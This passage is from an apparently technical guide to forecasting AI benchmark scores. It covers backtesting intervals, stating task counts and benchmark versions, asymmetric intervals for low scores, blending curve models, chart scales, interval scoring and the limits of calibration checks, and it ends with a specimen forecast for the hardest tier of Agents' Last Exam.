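| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.9 to 4.1 months | 0.9 months | yes, barely |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.8 to 4.1 months | 1.1 months | yes |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.8 to 4.1 months | 1.2 months | yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.8 to 4.1 months | 1.2 months | yes |
| SWE-bench | 0.7 to 4.0 months | 1.7 months | yes |
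| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.7 to 3.0 months | 3.8 months | no |
| MATH | 0.7 to 2.8 months | 4.2 months | no |

Five of the seven outcomes fall inside their intervals, close to the expected 5.6, but seven cases are too few to reliably reveal a problem. If the intervals contained only 60% of outcomes, four or more of the seven would still fall inside 71% of the time. The two misses are more informative than the count, because progress on both benchmarks was slower than their intervals allowed. This supports using a longer median doubling time than the plain average of the older benchmarks.

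Seven cases can support at most one adjustment, such as a single widening factor. Fitting a separate exponent for each stage of growth, as Wagenvoort did with 120 technologies, would mostly fit noise. To cover the result on Humanity's Last Exam, the intervals would have to be about a third wider on the log scale, which means an exponent of 1.34. Applying that exponent to the odds with Wagenvoort's rule would stretch the February 80% interval to about 5–88% and the July one to about 16–80%. The case for widening is weak because covering five out of seven results is close to what a good 80% interval should achieve. The February interval also has little room left to grow.

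Some choices can make a backtest look better than it should. Forecasting one benchmark from ten dates gives ten results that share the same jumps, so they provide little more evidence than one. The starting dates should follow a fixed rule, such as the day of the first published score, because someone who picks them by eye will tend to start just before a rise. The check above also ignores the order of events, since it "forecasts" MATH, which dates from 2021, with growth rates from 2024 and later. A strict version would base each forecast only on older benchmarks, but the first few forecasts would then have almost no data to draw on.

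If the goal is to forecast the best score to date, the backtest should include periods without a new record, such as a quarter in which the record stays at 4%, because the forecast also has to be right when the record doesn't change. The main backtest by Pimpale and colleagues counted errors only for record-setting models, so it skipped any test period without one. That is reasonable for judging how well a method predicts new records.

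## Reporting the forecast and scoring it later

The simulation produces 100,000 possible scores. Readers need only a few figures from it, plus enough detail to see what the forecast depends on and to check it later:

1. The latest score as a count, such as "6 successes in 240 tasks (2.5%)", with its date.
2. The exact quantity forecast, and the publication that will settle it.
3. The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The range from the 5th to the 95th is a 90% interval, and the range from the 25th to the 75th is a 50% interval.
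4. The curves and growth rates, with the weight given to each.
5. The event that would make the forecaster withdraw the forecast.

Much published work on benchmarks omits even the first item. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Counts, versions and the exact question

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long professional tasks, each taken from a project that an expert had completed. The tasks fall into three tiers of difficulty. Scripts grade most of the work, and the pass rate is the share of tasks that earn full credit.

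On the hardest tier, 2.6% has been reported for two different results, and someone who saw only the percentage could easily confuse them. In an earlier set of results, the tier had 35 tasks, and 2.6% was the average over 25 combinations of model and scaffold. The best agents completed three tasks, or 8.6%. In the version of 27 October 2026, the tier has 38 tasks, and 2.6% is the best score, or one completed task. The average is below 1%.

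Percentages can also obscure the number of tasks. An archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists 147 public tasks, but its scores of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra don't match any whole number of successes out of 147. They do match 58 and 52 out of 152. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the benchmark's organizers, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 30.6% on 152 tasks, but that score matches 45 successes out of 147 and no whole number out of 152. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the mismatch, and publishing the counts would remove the doubt.

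The benchmark version matters even more. With the same scaffolds as before, Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% and Astra 42.6% on the 122 tasks of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gains of five and eight points without a new model. The organizers replace some of the public tasks about every six months, and they planned to expand the whole collection from 1,500 tasks to 5,000 by the end of 2026. A forecast about "the best score on Agents' Last Exam" could therefore come true or fail because the tasks changed.

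The forecaster also has to name the measure and the permitted scaffolds. The v1.1 leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but averages 77.4% with partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the scaffold, so a forecast of 70% would have been too high for one scaffold and too low for the other.

### Why low scores need lopsided intervals

The leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists its top agent at 75.5% ± 4.7%. A symmetric margin does little harm at that level, but it fails for scores near zero. For one success in 38 tasks, the normal approximation gives 2.6% ± 5.1%, or −2.5% to 7.7%. Cutting the range off at zero removes the impossible negative values but leaves the upper end too low. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0.5% to 13.5%.

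Forecasts from low scores are lopsided for a similar reason. Suppose the median is 10% and the odds could be four times higher or lower. The interval then runs from 2.7% to 31%, so it extends 7 points below the median and 21 above. The record also can't fall, so the interval can't extend below the current score.

On ARC-AGI-3, an extreme case, the record with the standard scaffold rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. A symmetric interval around the first score that included the later one would have extended more than 60 points below zero.

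Ranges of dates are lopsided too. Suppose the best score is 2.5%, the curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100%, and the odds of success double every four months (80% interval 2.4 to 6.7 months). The median time for the score to reach 50% is then 21 months (80% interval 13 to 35 months).

Adding a 10% chance that no published score ever reaches 50% moves the median only slightly, to 22 months, but the forecast no longer has a 90th percentile, because the chance of having reached 50% stays below 90% at every date. A forecaster who still reports "13 to 35 months" is assuming, without saying so, that a score will eventually reach 50%. It is clearer to pick a date and give both probabilities, here a 56% chance of reaching 50% within 24 months and a 44% chance of not reaching it by then.

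### One blended interval or one per curve

The same starting score and growth rates give these forecasts for 16 months ahead, leaving out sampling error and jumps:

| Curve | Weight | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, capped at 100% | 25% | 40% | 13% to 100% |
| Logistic | 50% | 29% | 12% to 72% |
| Probit | 25% | 21% | 10% to 49% |
| All three blended | | 28% | 12% to 83% |

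The blended interval shows how likely each score is, which is what most readers want to know. It includes the forecaster's uncertainty about the curve, and others can score it later. Three separate intervals aren't a forecast until someone weights them, and a forecaster who publishes all three can point afterwards to whichever one contained the result.

Reporting a separate interval for each curve is useful because the weights used to combine them are mostly judgement. A reader who considers the exponential absurd at these scores can drop it and see that the high upper end came mainly from that curve. Separate intervals also show whether the uncertainty comes from limited data on growth, which more data would reduce, or from differences between the curves.

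It is best to make the blended interval the official forecast and print the curves below it. The forecaster has to blend the simulated scores, because a weighted average of the intervals' ends gives 12% to 73%, which contains only about 76% of the blended probability.

### How a chart's scale changes the conclusion

On a plain scale, equal heights are equal numbers of percentage points. On a logarithmic scale they are equal ratios of success rates, and on a log-odds scale they are equal ratios of odds. The table shows how much of the total rise each step in the Remote Labor Index record takes up on the three scales:

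| Step | Days | Plain | Logarithmic | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% to 4.17% | 110 (assumed) | 4% | 18% | 16% |
| 4.17% to 15.8% | 136 (assumed) | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| 15.8% to 41.3% | 131 | 66% | 34% | 40% |

The last two steps took about the same time. On the plain chart, the final step is more than twice as steep as the one before, so progress seems to be accelerating sharply. On the logarithmic chart, the final step is about a quarter less steep, so progress seems to be slowing. On the log-odds chart, the two steps are nearly equally steep.

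The slowdown on the logarithmic chart is partly an effect of the scale, because a success rate has less room to double as it nears 100%. A straight line on that chart can also run past 100% without visible warning. The log-odds chart avoids both problems, but few readers find log odds intuitive, so its axis should be labeled with unequally spaced percentages (1%, 3%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%). The plain chart is still useful for showing how much of the work agents can do.

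The scale also changes how reliable the early scores look. On a plain chart, the confidence interval for 6 successes in 240 is a bar near the bottom, much shorter than the one for 99 successes, but on the other two scales it is the longest bar. Neither of those scales can show a score of zero, so a zero needs a separate mark with an upper limit.

Error bars also cause problems because readers tend to treat every value inside them as equally likely. Arawjo instead uses gradient plots, in which the shading fades as values become less plausible. These plots suit lopsided forecasts well, and Arawjo cites research in which they led to better-calibrated judgements than bar charts with error bars.

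### The interval score

Once the result is known, the interval score measures how good an interval was. It rewards narrow intervals and penalizes misses. For an interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, and a result x:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the interval)

The distance is zero if x lies inside the interval. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which the interval misses x adds 10 to the score. For a 90% interval, each point adds 20.

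The best score on the Remote Labor Index on 9 November 2026 was 41.3%. Here are four 80% intervals for that score, the last two of which are invented.

| Interval | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% to 76% (simulation from February) | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 17% to 70% (simulation from July) | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 20% to 40% | 20 | 10 × 1.3 = 13 | 33 |
| 5% to 15% | 10 | 10 × 26.3 = 263 | 273 |

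The interval from 20% to 40% has the best score even though it missed, because it was narrow and nearly right. Counting only hits and misses would have tied it for last with the interval that missed by 26 points.

With this penalty, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one point always worsens the score by one point, but it also reduces the penalty by ten whenever the result is higher. The change improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher result exceeds one in ten, so the best upper end is the forecaster's 90th percentile. By the same argument, the best lower end is the 10th.

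Forecasters should choose the scoring scale before the result comes in, because it can change which forecast scores better. Suppose the result is 3%, and one forecast gave an interval from 0.5% to 5% and another from 2% to 9%. Both intervals contain the result, so the narrower one scores better. The first is narrower in percentage points (4.5 against 7), but the second is narrower in log odds (1.6 against 2.3). Percentage points suit questions about how much work agents can do, and log odds suit a test of the growth model. A fair comparison also uses forecasts made at the same time. The July simulation, for example, had five more months of information than February's.

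### Why a few results cannot prove calibration

Ten resolved forecasts are a poor test of whether 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time. If the intervals' true coverage is only 60%, there is still a 17% chance that eight or more of the ten will contain the result. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance that six or fewer will. It takes roughly 30 independent forecasts to have a good chance of telling 60% coverage from 80%, and about 110 to tell 70% from 80%.

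Benchmark forecasts are far from independent because the same few models set the records, so one strong new model can make every earlier forecast too low at once. On Snorkel AI's site in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led benchmarks of financial modeling, scientific workflows and terminal-based engineering, while Opus 5.5 led four software benchmarks.

The earlier correction for clustered tasks also applies to forecasts, so n forecasts whose outcomes have correlation ρ count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts count as 1.8 and a hundred count as just under two. A forecaster who covers ten benchmarks in one year may therefore learn mainly whether that year was fast or slow. Forecasts from several years help more than extra benchmarks from the same year.

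Past forecasts made from low starting scores have missed, which is a reason to keep the upper side of an interval wide even after a run of successful forecasts. It also helps to score a simple alternative forecast, such as a logistic curve drawn through the last two record scores, on the same questions, because some of the luck affects both forecasts and cancels out when they are compared.

### A specimen report

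The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam suits an example forecast because its best published score is still below 5%. That score is probably out of date. The best overall score has risen from 26.2% in the earlier results to 45.9% on the v1.1 leaderboard, though partly on different tasks, and the leaderboard doesn't list scores by tier. The example forecast therefore measures growth from June 2026, when Sun and colleagues first released the paper.

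The simulation draws the starting log odds from a normal distribution with a mean of −3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the values for one success in 38 tasks. It keeps the earlier allowance for jumps. The percentiles are accurate to about one task, or 2.6 percentage points. The chance that the forecast will be void is a judgement.

> This forecast, made on 5 December 2026, is for the best pass rate on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam by 31 March 2027. The best published score, from October 2026, is 1 success in 38 tasks (2.6%). Any model and scaffold counts if it is tested on the same 38 tasks. The benchmark's paper or official leaderboard will settle the forecast, which is void if neither publishes a new score for those tasks (a 50% chance). The median is 18%, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 7% and 43%, and the 5th and 95th are 3% and 90%. The chance that no model reaches 50%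 by then is about 80%. The forecast gives 50% weight to a logistic curve and 25% each to exponential and probit curves, with a ceiling between 85% and 100%. It gives equal weight to two estimates of the doubling time of the odds, 3.5 months from older benchmarks and 3.6 months from general capability, each uncertain by a factor of about two. A published score on this tier for any model released since September 2026 would replace this forecast.
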